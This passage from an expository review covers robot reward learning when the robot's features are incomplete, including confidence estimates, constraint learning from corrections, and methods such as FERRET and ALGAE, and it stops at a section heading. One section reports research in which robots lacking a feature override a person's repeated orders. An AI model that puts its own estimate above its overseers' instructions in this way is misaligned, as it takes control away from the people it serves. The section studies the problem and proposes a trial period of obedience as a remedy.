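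More data of the same kind can't help when the errors are consistent. In an earlier example, β̂ was 1/16 for a person who pushed the cup down and sideways, mainly to get it away from their chest. Someone who wants only to lower the cup might push in exactly the same way while reaching up from a low chair. Their β̂ would also be 1/16, because the formula depends only on the forces.

The model that β measures has two parts: a list of features and an assumption about how people act on their preferences. A fault in either makes the person's behaviour look random, so β alone can't show which is at fault. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two. The robot would need a different kind of evidence to do so, such as a second push after the person stands up. The sideways force would disappear if the chair had caused it, and remain if the person wanted the cup further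 away.

The robot's model of people is almost certainly wrong in some way. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any standard model, including the noisily rational one. They analysed mathematically how far behaviour can depart from each model before the robot infers the wrong reward.

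Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are can be harmless. *Should Robots be Obedient?* considers a robot that has no prior and picks the weights that make the person's choices most probable. If this robot assumes the wrong noise level, its estimated weights are all too large or too small by the same factor, so it still chooses the same actions. This doesn't hold for a robot that starts from a prior, because the assumed noise level determines how far the evidence moves its estimate. The result also covers only errors in the amount of noise, not a consistent bias such as always pushing sideways.

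### Ruling hypotheses out

Under the noisily rational model, Bayes' rule can make a hypothesis less probable but never rules it out. A different kind of test eliminates hypotheses and checks whether any are left. Suppose the coffee arm's weight on height is between 0 and 1. The person pushes the cup down, which makes sense only if the weight is above 0.6. Later they push it up to clear their hand on the table. If height were all that mattered, this second push would require a weight below 0.4. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the person must care about something besides height.

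One mistake can produce the same result. If the true weight is 0.7 and the person once knocks the cup upwards by accident, the robot eliminates every weight above 0.4, including the right one, and the next good push eliminates the rest.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, built a learning method on elimination. It learns a safety constraint, a limit that the robot's plan must respect, while the cost of the task itself stays fixed. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The constraint is a weighted sum of r features plus a fixed term,

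g_θ(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_rφ_r(ξ),

and a plan ξ is safe if g_θ(ξ) is at most zero. The robot chooses the plan that minimises

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g_θ(ξ)),

where J is the task cost. The logarithm makes B rise steeply as the plan approaches the edge of the safe region, and γ sets how much this counts.

The person corrects the robot with a direction a, such as left or up, and the strength of the correction doesn't matter. The robot then keeps only the weights that satisfy

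a · ∇B(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 and g_θ(ξ) < 0.

The gradient ∇B points in the direction B rises fastest, so the left inequality removes weights under which the correction would have made the plan worse. The right inequality removes weights under which the plan was already unsafe, because Xie and colleagues assume that people step in before the robot crosses the limit.

From the weights that remain, the robot picks a central one, the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Its plan is already the best one for those weights, so the gradient there is zero and the next cut passes exactly through them. A cut through this centre removes at least a fraction 1/r of the remaining volume when there are two or more weights. This leads to a limit on the number of corrections:

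K = ⌈ln(τ_r ρ^r / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)⌉.

V₀ is the volume of the box of weights that the robot starts with, ρ is the radius of a ball of weights that the person would accept, and τ_r is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. After K cuts, the remaining region would be smaller than the ball of acceptable weights. But correct cuts never remove any of that ball, so the robot must have reached acceptable weights before then. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, each between −6 and 2, and ρ = 0.02, the formula gives 16 corrections, and the method needed about 12 on average. Xie and colleagues leave out τ and give about 17 for the formula.

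The guarantee requires that corrections point the right way on average, that the person gives them while the plan is still safe, and that the starting box contains the ball of acceptable weights. The designer also has to guess ρ. If the person is still unhappy after K corrections, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Xie and colleagues decide whether the starting box is at fault by checking whether the weights end up very close to its edge. If they do, the method declares misspecification. The proof behind this check assumes that acceptable weights exist outside the box for the same features, so it covers a weight range that the designer set too narrowly, but not a feature that the designer left out.

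In the one-weight example, each cut through the middle halves the interval. If the person's true weight is 1.3, every correction pushes the estimate higher, from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875 and on towards the edge at 1, so the check works. If the person instead alternates between pushing the cup down and lifting it over their hand, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, and settles near 0.67. That is far from either edge, so the method would return it as the learned weight. The person's continued corrections would be better evidence of a missing feature than the position of the weights.

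Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 people. In two computer games, participants used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. The robots could not locate the gate or the slot. Participants then corrected a real arm by hand while it learned to pour water into a sink as it moved past.

| Task | Successful trials | Corrections in successful trials (average) |
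|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are small numbers of corrections, but the study did not test whether the method can detect misspecification with real people. A trial in the games counted as a failure after 25 corrections, but the drone's constraint had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100, so K is above 340 even if the ball of acceptable weights is as large as the box allows. Xie and colleagues tested the declaration of misspecification only in the pendulum simulation, where they put one true weight outside the starting box.

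Wrong corrections were identified as the main reason for failed trials. In one drone trial, the participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and could not undo the effect.

A later method, from *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tolerates such mistakes. It learns from answers about which of two movements is better, instead of from physical corrections. The program collects the answers in batches of N and gives each candidate reward one vote for every answer it agrees with. It keeps every candidate with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down, where γ is now the largest share of false answers the designer expects. With ten answers and γ = 0.2, a candidate needs eight votes, so the true reward survives if no more than two answers are false. If candidates had to agree with all N answers, a single false answer would eliminate the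 true reward.

In a simulated walking task, the best possible score was about 473. With no false answers, the method scored 459 and an existing method scored 444. With 30% false answers, the scores fell to 417 and 277. A program gave all the answers, and the researchers flipped some of them at random, so the test didn't include the consistent errors that people make.

Tolerance also makes a missing feature harder to detect. Suppose a person pushes the cup down eight times and lifts it over their hand twice. With γ = 0.2, every height weight above 0.6 gets eight votes, so the robot keeps those weights and treats the two upward pushes as mistakes. If the person had pushed five times each way, no weight would get more than five votes and the contradiction would be clear. The designer can't protect the true objective from occasional mistakes without also dismissing occasional signs that no objective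 fits.

### Ignoring, averaging, asking and obeying

Since no test determines why an input fits badly, the robot's response has to be reasonable under several explanations. Bobu and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the most probable β is below some threshold for every weighting. The designer can set the threshold using simulated demonstrations whose objective is known. Bobu and colleagues also describe several responses for different settings.

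A robot that does its own work close to a person can discard the input and carry on. This is the best response if the person bumped into the arm or leaned on it, because learning from the contact could only make a good objective worse. The arm can still give way like a spring, even though the robot doesn't learn from the push. But if the person was pushing the arm away to protect their chest, they will have to push again on every run, because the robot will discard the correction each time.

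The robot can also keep the input and plan for the lowest average cost under its updated belief. Since the cost is a weighted sum, this is the same as planning with the average weights. In the four-route example, the average weights after the route (1, 1) are 0.5 for height and 0.5 for the laptop, the same as before the person's input. After (1, 0), they are 0.27 and 0.73. The softened update for pushes approximates this calculation. Averaging suits a robot that can't stop mid-movement to ask, when the candidate objectives partly explain the person's input, because the robot's response grows smoothly with the evidence.

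Bobu and colleagues also suggest multiplying each cost by β before averaging, so that the robot gives priority to what it is most certain about. After (1, 0), this shifts the balance to about 0.05 for height and 0.95 for the laptop. The robot then learns the person's preference sooner if they care about the laptop, but makes the same mistake more strongly if the laptop was only a stand-in for the person's body.

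When a person and a robot work together, such as by carrying an object between them, Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask. The answer can provide information that further analysis of the same pushes would not. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives an example with a known feature, distance from the laptop. If this distance varies widely across a person's demonstrations, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, each feature's weight appears only multiplied by that feature's β, so if β is near zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

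The robot in that paper looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones, both in simulation and when people taught a real arm. But it can ask only about features it already has, so it could ask about the laptop but not about the person's chest.

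Questions also take up the person's time, and many will be unnecessary if poorly explained input is rare. Suppose the robot's features explain 95 of every 100 pushes, and its alarm goes off for 90% of the poorly explained pushes and 10% of the others. The robot will then stop about 14 times per 100 pushes, and nine or ten of those will be false alarms. The real β̂ values for single pushes overlapped heavily, so a robot would do better to wait for several suspicious pushes before asking, unless a mistake would be dangerous.

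The remaining option is to obey for now without learning. *Should Robots be Obedient?* compares obeying every order with acting on the robot's own estimate of what the person wants. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes errs, the best robot gains more reward on average than one that always obeys. For instance, a self-driving car shouldn't hand over control because a child accidentally switched it to manual.

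Missing features can reverse this advantage. Suppose a robot represents only two features and can choose among three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting makes the middle action better than both of the others. If the person orders the middle action for a reason that the robot can't represent, the robot will override the order however often the person repeats it. In the paper's simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have.

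The paper's remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had heard no others. A robot that picks the most probable weights without a prior should almost always pass this check, because it can usually find a weighting that makes a single order best. If it often fails, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

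The check weakens as the robot gains features. With one feature and ten actions, only the two actions with the highest and lowest values can ever be best, so orders given for unrelated reasons would pass about 20% of the time. With nine or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some weighting, barring coincidences in their feature values. Every order would then pass, even if the robot lacked the one feature that mattered.

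An arm that obeys a push without learning from it would follow the deformed path and leave the weights unchanged, as the 2017 trajectory deformation method did. This is the best response when the person is present, competent and able to guide the whole movement. It also limits the harm if the robot is wrong about why the person pushed. If they meant to protect their chest, the cup moves away for that stretch of the path, and if they slipped, the robot's objective is unchanged. The coffee arm could follow the pushes while moving and ask about them after putting the cup down.

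These papers don't compare all of the responses on a real arm, so the choice depends mostly on how harmful each mistake would be. Bobu and colleagues also wanted to explore a response that does more than limit the damage. When confidence is very low for every weighting, the robot could switch to a richer hypothesis space, though this would require more data and computation.

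## Asking the person to teach the missing feature (from 2021)

A robot that discounts a correction it can't explain avoids a bad update, but it repeats the mistake on the next run, such as carrying coffee past the person's chest. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot stop and ask the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm through a few short movements, and a small neural network learns the feature from these. The robot then goes back to the correction it couldn't explain.

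### Features built from demonstrations

Earlier researchers had built new features from demonstrations of the task. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, extended maximum margin planning, which learns the costs of a map from an expert's routes. When the program's best route differed from the expert's, the extended method trained a classifier to distinguish places on the two routes and added the classifier's output as a new feature. When the original method had only an aerial photograph and blurred copies of it, it planned routes little better than straight lines. The first feature the extended method built from the same images mostly detected roads. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) built features by joining simpler ones into logical conjunctions. Both methods still needed simpler features to start from.

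Deep inverse reinforcement learning removes that need. A neural network computes the reward directly from the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects, and training adjusts the network until that reward explains the demonstrations. But very different rewards can explain the same few demonstrations. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of their method, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that someone who carries a cup around a laptop may also happen to keep the cup upright, so one demonstration doesn't show which of the two they cared about.

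### What the person shows the robot

Bobu and colleagues therefore asked for a new kind of input, the feature trace, which concerns a single feature. It is a movement from states where the feature is strongly present to states where it is absent, with the feature decreasing throughout. To teach closeness to their body, the person holds the cup just in front of their chest and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They do the same from other heights and in other directions. If they mind the cup more in front of them than at their side, they make the forward traces longer. The traces need to vary because repeating the same one teaches the robot nothing new.

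A trace doesn't have to show a good way to do the task, so it can cover bad states that a sensible demonstration would avoid. Reaching those states can be awkward on a real arm. For example, to teach the robot to keep a cup upright, the person starts with the cup upside down, so the cup has to be empty.

The person could instead rate individual states with numbers, but Bobu and colleagues expected this to take very many ratings, and people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences. With a trace, the person only has to put states in roughly the right order. The person needs numbers only when a trace can't run from the feature's highest value to its lowest, and can then give a percentage for where in the feature's range the trace starts or ends.

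### From ten traces to 7,500 comparisons

The new feature is a network with two layers of 64 units, which takes a state s and returns a number φ(s). To train it, the robot compares pairs of states from the traces using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options:

P(s > s') = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s'))].

This is the probability that s has more of the feature than s'. It has the same form as the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1, so the network can learn from a trace even if the feature sometimes changes in the wrong direction along it.

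Within a trace, every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. That alone would allow one trace to fall from 1 to 0.6 and another from 0.5 to 0, even though both began at the person's chest. The robot therefore also treats the starting states of all the traces as tied with each other, and does the same with the end states. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(s > s') − ½ Σ [log P(s > s') + log P(s' > s)],

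where the first sum runs over the ordered pairs and the second over the ties.

Suppose the network gives the cup a value of 0.9 at 10 centimetres from the chest and 0.4 at 30 centimetres. If a trace passes through the nearer state first, the model gives this order a probability of 62%, and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If the two values were swapped, the probability would be 38% and the pair would add 0.97. The loss from a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when its two values are equal.

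A few traces produce a large number of comparisons. In the experiments on a real arm, the average trace had 39 states. A trace of that length contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten of them contain 7,410. There are also 45 ways to pair ten starting states and 45 ways to pair ten end states, which gives 90 ties and a total of 7,500 comparisons. (The 2022 account gives the average length as 31 states, which would make 4,740.)

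The total of 741 comparisons overstates how much the person has taught the robot. The order of each pair of neighbouring states in a trace determines the order of all the other pairs, so 38 of the comparisons imply the rest. The traces also give only the order of the states, so how steeply the feature falls between the chest and a comfortable distance depends partly on the network and on how the recorded states are spaced.

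Without extra weight, the 90 ties would have little influence among so many ordered pairs, and Bobu and colleagues found that training could then produce a feature whose starting values differed widely between traces. So they added each tie to the data five times and multiplied its loss by ten, which made the 90 ties count as much as 4,500 ordinary comparisons.

### Returning to the original push

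In the 2022 account, the robot measures how far the arm deviates from its path 100 times a second while the person pushes. It uses the first measurement to estimate β̂, its confidence that the known features explain the push. If β̂ is below 0.1, the arm pauses and asks for traces. In the earlier example with forces of 3 down and 4 sideways, β̂ was 1/16, so the arm would pause. When the sideways force was only 0.5, β̂ was 4, so the arm would update its weights. The threshold suits only one value of λ, the penalty on effort, because doubling λ halves every β̂. Bobu and colleagues did not tune the threshold extensively.

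After training, the robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero. The arm can now measure closeness to the person's chest, but its plan stays the same because the traces don't show how much closeness matters compared with height or the laptop. The robot learns that from the recorded push. It recomputes the feature totals with the new feature included, then applies one-at-a-time learning, which updates only the weight of the feature whose total changed most.

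In an earlier example, a push away from the chest changed height by −0.05 and nearness to the laptop by +0.2, and one-at-a-time learning wrongly cut the laptop weight from 0.5 to 0.3. If the arm now has a feature for closeness to the chest, and the same push lowers that feature's total from 0.6 to 0.1, this is the largest of the three changes, so the arm updates only the new feature's weight. With α = 1, that weight rises from 0 to 0.5, and the laptop weight stays at 0.5. The arm then returns to where it was before the lesson and continues along a new path.

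### Six features on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested whether traces from an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm worked, could teach a seven-joint arm six features:

- height above the table;
- how far the cup tilts from upright;
- being within 30 centimetres of a laptop, measured horizontally;
- the same laptop feature, tested with the laptop in a position that was not in the training data;
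- closeness to a person, with a wider zone in front of them than at their sides;
- being above either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them.

The expert gave 20 traces for each feature except the moved laptop and the two objects, which had 40. The researchers trained networks on random selections of these traces and compared the results with the true feature at 10,000 states spread over the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any trace. The learned features had much smaller errors than untrained networks (F(1,113) = 372.0), and the errors generally shrank as the number of traces grew. Four traces were enough for the table and the laptop. For the two objects, the network learned only the feature's rough shape.

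The choice of inputs caused more trouble. Describing the scene completely would take 97 numbers, many of them redundant. When the hand moves away from the laptop, the elbow usually moves too, so a network trained on only ten traces may learn to track the elbow. The researchers cut the list to 36 numbers, 27 for the positions of joints and objects and nine for the orientation of the hand. Even then, the network learned considerably worse features for the moved laptop and for closeness to a person, the feature the coffee arm lacks.

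For their main results, Bobu and colleagues therefore gave the network only positions or only orientations, whichever suited the feature. A robot in someone's home wouldn't know which to use. They also tried an automatic rule, which trains one network on each set of inputs using half of the traces and keeps the set whose network better predicts the other half. It chose correctly in about 85% of experiments, but the learned feature was worse when it chose wrongly. The robot could also ask the person whether position or orientation matters, but that wouldn't remove every misleading input, since the 27 positions still overlap. When the researchers gave the network just the nine positions relevant to the two objects, it also learned the finer detail.

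### Traces against demonstrations

To test whether the person would do better to demonstrate the whole task, Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning in three tasks. In each task, two features mattered equally, but the robot had only one of them. It also had a feature for the cup's angle, which didn't matter. The missing feature concerned the laptop, the table or closeness to a person, depending on the task.

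To be fair to the older method, the researchers also gave its network the known features and had an expert choose varied demonstrations, some of which focused on the missing feature. Each method got up to ten examples, and the demonstrations, which averaged 61 states, were longer than the traces.

The researchers measured how far the learned reward was from the true one across the arm's reach. Feature Expansive Reward Learning had the smaller error with any number of examples (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), and its error fell with more examples. The other method's error showed no such trend up to ten demonstrations, although Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that many more demonstrations might help.

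They then planned paths between 100 pairs of start and end points under each learned reward, and scored these paths by the true reward. The paths were better with feature traces (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001), but the advantage was far smaller than for reward error. After allowing for the task and the amount of data, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the remaining variation in reward error, but only about 2.5% of the remaining variation in path quality. This may be partly because many paths never come near the laptop or the person, and each path crosses only a few of the states where a reward can be wrong.

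The 595 degrees of freedom suggest 600 training runs, but these runs drew repeatedly on the same small pools of expert traces and demonstrations. They show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky selection from those pools, but not how much it would vary between teachers.

The 2022 account adds a harder test in which the robot starts with no features. The expert taught one, two or three features separately and then gave one to three demonstrations to set their weights, while the other method learned from 10 to 30 demonstrations. Teaching with traces again produced learned rewards closer to the true ones (F(1,535) = 148.8). The paths did not differ significantly over the three tasks together, but they did over the two tasks that combined several features. When only height above the table mattered, ordinary demonstrations worked just as well.

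### Twelve people with a cursor

Feature traces are meant for people who don't know how the algorithm works. Because of the pandemic, Bobu and colleagues moved their planned study of such users from the real arm to a simulator, where 12 participants dragged the arm with a cursor. Participants first practised by teaching the robot to stay 30 centimetres from a person, and saw how their traces turned out. They then gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, the laptop, and closeness to a person.

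The features that novices taught had far lower errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001), and their errors did not differ significantly from those of features taught by experts in the same simulator (p = 0.096). With only 12 participants, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and experts, and Bobu and colleagues expect novices to do somewhat worse.

The features participants taught were useful when only one was missing. The researchers added each participant's feature to the robot's list and used an expert's pushes to set the weights. The resulting rewards were closer to the truth than those deep inverse reinforcement learning produced from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). But in the 2022 account, the advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its whole reward from novices' features. This could also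 be a problem for a robot that keeps adding features over months in someone's home, because the errors in each one can add up.

Participants generally felt they had taught the robot successfully, and those who taught best were more confident before they saw the results (p = 0.001). The evidence that they found the method intuitive was weaker. Several complained that the cursor made it hard to produce the traces they had in mind, so guiding a real arm by hand might be easier. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds and 11 were men, and Bobu and colleagues caution against applying the results to the general population.

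### What a person has to know

The experimenters also told participants which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. At home, the person would have to work out the feature alone. Bobu and colleagues consider it fair to assume that someone who has just pushed the arm knows what they were trying to correct, but they did not test this. Even a person who knows what is wrong may not be able to trace it, and Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a wish too abstract to teach this way. Someone may not know whether the arm's speed, its closeness or the hot coffee is making them uneasy, and each would need different traces. Sharp limits, such as a line the cup must never cross, are also cumbersome to teach with gradual movements.

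A study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests that people benefit from being told what to focus on. Twelve people gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations after one of three kinds of request. The robot asked with no explanation, first showed them what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. With the full range of rewards scaled to 1, the quality of the learned behaviour changed by −0.018, −0.016 and +0.021 respectively (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). Watching the robot's mistakes was no better than getting no explanation. Part of the gain came from a learning rule that gave the named feature extra weight, which the researchers could justify only for requests that named a feature.

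A robot that lacks a feature can't name it, so its request will be closer to the first two kinds. The evidence is indirect, though, because these participants gave demonstrations of the task instead of traces. The experimenters had also already told them everything the robot should take into account.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could help choose where the traces begin. It could train several networks on the traces collected so far and ask for the next one to start from a state where the networks disagree. For example, if all the traces start in front of the person, the networks may give very different values at the person's side, so the robot would ask for a trace from there.

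### From detection to new feature

In these experiments the robot was always missing a feature. Neither account reports how often the arm stopped when it should have, or when it should not have. The study participants never pushed the robot during a task, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. The studies therefore give some support to the separate parts of the procedure, but they did not test the whole sequence with an ordinary person, from an unexplained push, through a lesson, to a robot that behaves as the person wished.

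The rate of false alarms matters more here than it did for the softened update. If that update misjudges a clumsy push, the person may have to push again. After the same mistake here, the robot would interrupt the task and ask for ten traces of a feature that doesn't exist. The algorithm also gives the person no way to say that nothing is missing.

Bobu and colleagues propose two ways for the robot to check a new feature before relying on it. It could estimate β̂ again with the feature included, or it could show the person either the feature or the behaviour it leads to and let them decide. In the example with forces of 3 down and 4 sideways, β̂ was low because the sideways force changed nothing the robot could measure. If the new feature responds to sideways movement, only the full push reproduces all the feature changes, so no effort counts as wasted and β̂ becomes very large.

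This test would expose a learned feature unrelated to the push, but not one that merely resembles the right feature. If the network had learned distance from the wall behind the person instead of distance from the person, the sideways force would change that distance too, and β̂ would be just as high. A better test would be to show the person how the arm would move after they change seats.

### When the robot has the feature but the laptop has moved

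Low confidence doesn't always call for a new feature. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while the laptop stood in one place. Because the laptop never moved, the network may have learned to avoid that part of the table instead. When someone moves the laptop and the arm passes over it, the person pushes the arm away. The old feature is zero around the new position, so it can't explain the push. The robot would ask for traces and learn a second laptop feature, then perhaps a third the next time the laptop moves. Each added feature increases the risk that one of them will fit a later correction by accident.

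With Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the person can prevent this by giving traces with the laptop in several positions, as the expert did for the moved laptop. Lourenço and colleagues wanted the robot to adjust the old feature without another lesson. Their robot shifts the planned and corrected paths by the distance the laptop moved, as though the laptop were still in its old place. It then re-estimates β̂ for each feature. If a feature explains the shifted correction, the robot moves that feature along with the laptop. If none does, it asks the person to teach a new one.

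They tried this on a simulated arm with one feature for a laptop and another for a vase. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero on the planned and corrected paths. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature was still zero. The correction was therefore consistent with avoiding the laptop, so the robot moved the laptop feature.

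This is a single worked example in which the robot knew which object had moved and each correction concerned one feature. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that a robot that didn't know this could try the shift for each object in turn. They did not test the case where the feature really is missing, and rely on the 2021 method to handle it.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Even a careful trace can leave it unclear which object the person means, as with the cup beside the laptop in the simulations by Ngui and colleagues. Their method, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), replays the same robot movement while the person moves objects until the movement becomes acceptable.

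Suppose the robot's hand passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and 20 from the cup. Dragging the hand 30 centimetres away might increase these distances to 40 and 50. Both distances increase along the trace, so the network could learn either one. If the person moves the laptop instead, the hand's distance from the laptop grows to 40 centimetres while its distance from the cup stays at 20. A feature based on the cup then has the same value throughout the trace, so the Bradley–Terry model would give every ordered pair a probability of 50%, and training couldn't improve on that without using the laptop. The arm's posture, height and path length haven't changed either, so they can't explain the edit.

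For the same reason, traces made by moving objects can't teach the robot about its own speed or posture. Ngui and colleagues intend the two kinds of trace to complement each other. They collect both in extended reality, where the person works with a virtual robot and virtual objects. The virtual setup also makes it safe to start a trace in a bad state. Someone teaching the coffee arm could begin with the cup against a virtual person's chest, then move either the arm or the person.

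The researchers tested three new networks alongside Feature Expansive Reward Learning. The relational model receives a list of facts r about each object, including its type, its distance from the robot's hand and its position relative to the hand. Moving the laptop to the left therefore looks the same to this model as moving the hand to the right. One small network g scores every object, and the model combines the scores as

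φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r) / τ)),

with τ = 0.5, before scaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. The sum runs over the objects, and softplus is a smooth function that keeps the value positive. The expression inside it is close to the highest single score. With scores of 3 for the laptop and −2 for the cup, for example, it comes to 3.00, so a harmless cup barely affects the feature.

The other two are graph models. They represent the hand, the objects and their corners as points, and pass information between the points to determine which relationships matter. One of them limits the influence of large or distant objects.

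The four networks had to learn that the arm should avoid the laptop:

| Network | Laptop alone, arm moved | Laptop alone, laptop moved | Cup beside laptop, arm moved | Cup beside laptop, laptop moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Expansive Reward Learning | Learned | Only small areas over the laptop | Couldn't tell laptop from cup | Didn't connect the feature to the laptop |
| Relational model | Learned | Learned | Couldn't tell laptop from cup | Close to the true feature |
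| Graph models | Learned, one of them only with more traces | Area too wide | Couldn't tell laptop from cup | Area too wide |

The relational model did best here because Ngui and colleagues had given it the relationship it needed. So changing the kind of input is not enough, and the network must also be able to use it.

The graph models did better in a test where the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers added closed-cup traces in which all states were tied, to teach the networks that position didn't matter when the cup was closed. The graph models' error for the closed cup was close to zero. No design was the most accurate in every test.

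Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves, so a user study is still needed to test whether people think of moving the laptop when the robot is at fault, and whether they move only the object they care about. If someone clears the laptop and the cup away together, the ambiguity returns. The researchers also entered by hand each object's attributes, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. A person who cares about some other property would still be asking for something the robot can't represent.

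## Finding missing features with language and learned representations (from 2023)

To teach the coffee arm a feature by hand, a person has to work out what is missing and then trace it about ten times. From 2023, researchers tried to reduce this work by giving the robot information about what people tend to care about. They took this information from people's judgements of which movements are alike, and later from language models. A remark such as "keep it away from me" can often be used by a language model to identify a feature the designer forgot. This takes seconds, but the suggested feature can be plausible and wrong, and most of these methods still rely on a person to notice that something is missing.

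### Asking which movements are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, collected people's judgements before the robot had any particular objective to learn. A person watches three movements and picks the two that are most similar. Two movements may follow different routes and still both keep the cup low and far from the laptop, and someone who cares about those things will pair them. A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and training brings the lists of similar movements closer together. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, one part of the loss is

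max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. A matching term starts from B instead of A. The robot then learns each person's preferences from these numbers, without designed features.

In simulation with a seven-joint arm, the network learned almost nothing useful from 100 answers, but with 1,000 it predicted preferences better than the alternatives. Ten people then gave 100 answers each in a scene where only height and the laptop mattered. The network trained on their pooled answers predicted these two features about twice as well as an untrained one (p < 0.0001). The trained network also helped the robot learn the preferences of a person whose answers were not in the training data (p = 0.043).

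Some participants struggled to judge similarity when both features changed, even though the experimenters had told them which two features mattered. The method also has no test for a missing feature. If nobody thought about hot coffee near a person's chest while comparing movements, the learned numbers might not reflect it, and nobody could tell by looking at them because they are unlabeled.

### Proposing a feature and testing it

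Language models made it possible to add features with names. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with a few demonstrations and an incomplete list of features. Their method, ALGAE, repeats a cycle:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current features and weights.
2. A language model receives this path, the person's demonstration, a description of the scene and the names of the known features. It names one new feature that would explain the difference between the two paths.
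3. The language model writes code that calculates the feature from the positions of the arm and the objects.
4. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, now with the new feature included.
5. The robot plans again, and the cycle repeats if its path is still too far from the demonstration.

The coffee-carrying arm's planned path would run past the person's chest, and the demonstration would go around it. A language model given both paths would probably suggest distance from the person as the missing feature, which could be written in a few lines of code instead of learned from ten traces.

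The comparison in the last step could reveal a missing feature, since a gap that no weighting closes means the list is incomplete. In their simulations, however, Peng and colleagues measured this gap with the true features, including the missing one, which a real robot would not have. They suggest that a person could judge the new behaviour instead. ALGAE also has no equivalent of β. A clumsy demonstration leaves a gap too, and because the language model is always prompted for a feature that isn't on the list, it will supply one whether or not anything is missing. By contrast, in the related method from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), the language model infers hidden preferences from changes in behaviour and can ask the person when it is uncertain.

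Inverse reinforcement learning partly protects ALGAE from wrong guesses about the missing feature. A feature unrelated to the demonstrations should get little weight, and because the demonstrations are still unexplained, the next cycle produces another proposal. But if the person sat in the same chair during every demonstration, distance from the chair would explain their behaviour as well as distance from the person. ALGAE would then add distance from the chair and stop proposing features. Because it never removes a feature, this one would stay on the list even after someone found the mistake.

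The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm that carried coffee and lacked one feature. After training, they moved the object that the feature concerned. A score of 1 means the robot chose the best available path and 0 the worst:

| Method | Laptop | Height above table | Cup angle | Closeness to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Language model lists all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
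| Language model also sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop. For closeness to a person, the feature the coffee arm lacks, it did no better than a language model that wrote the whole reward without seeing a demonstration. Each score averages only a few runs, so small differences mean little.

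ALGAE also learned from three demonstrations per task on a real four-legged robot with an arm. It again did better than the language model alone, which had included irrelevant features such as the robot's position relative to every object in the room. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) also has a language model write the whole reward as code, but it searches for code that fits expert behaviour, and an engineer can read the result.

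### Editing the list with a sentence

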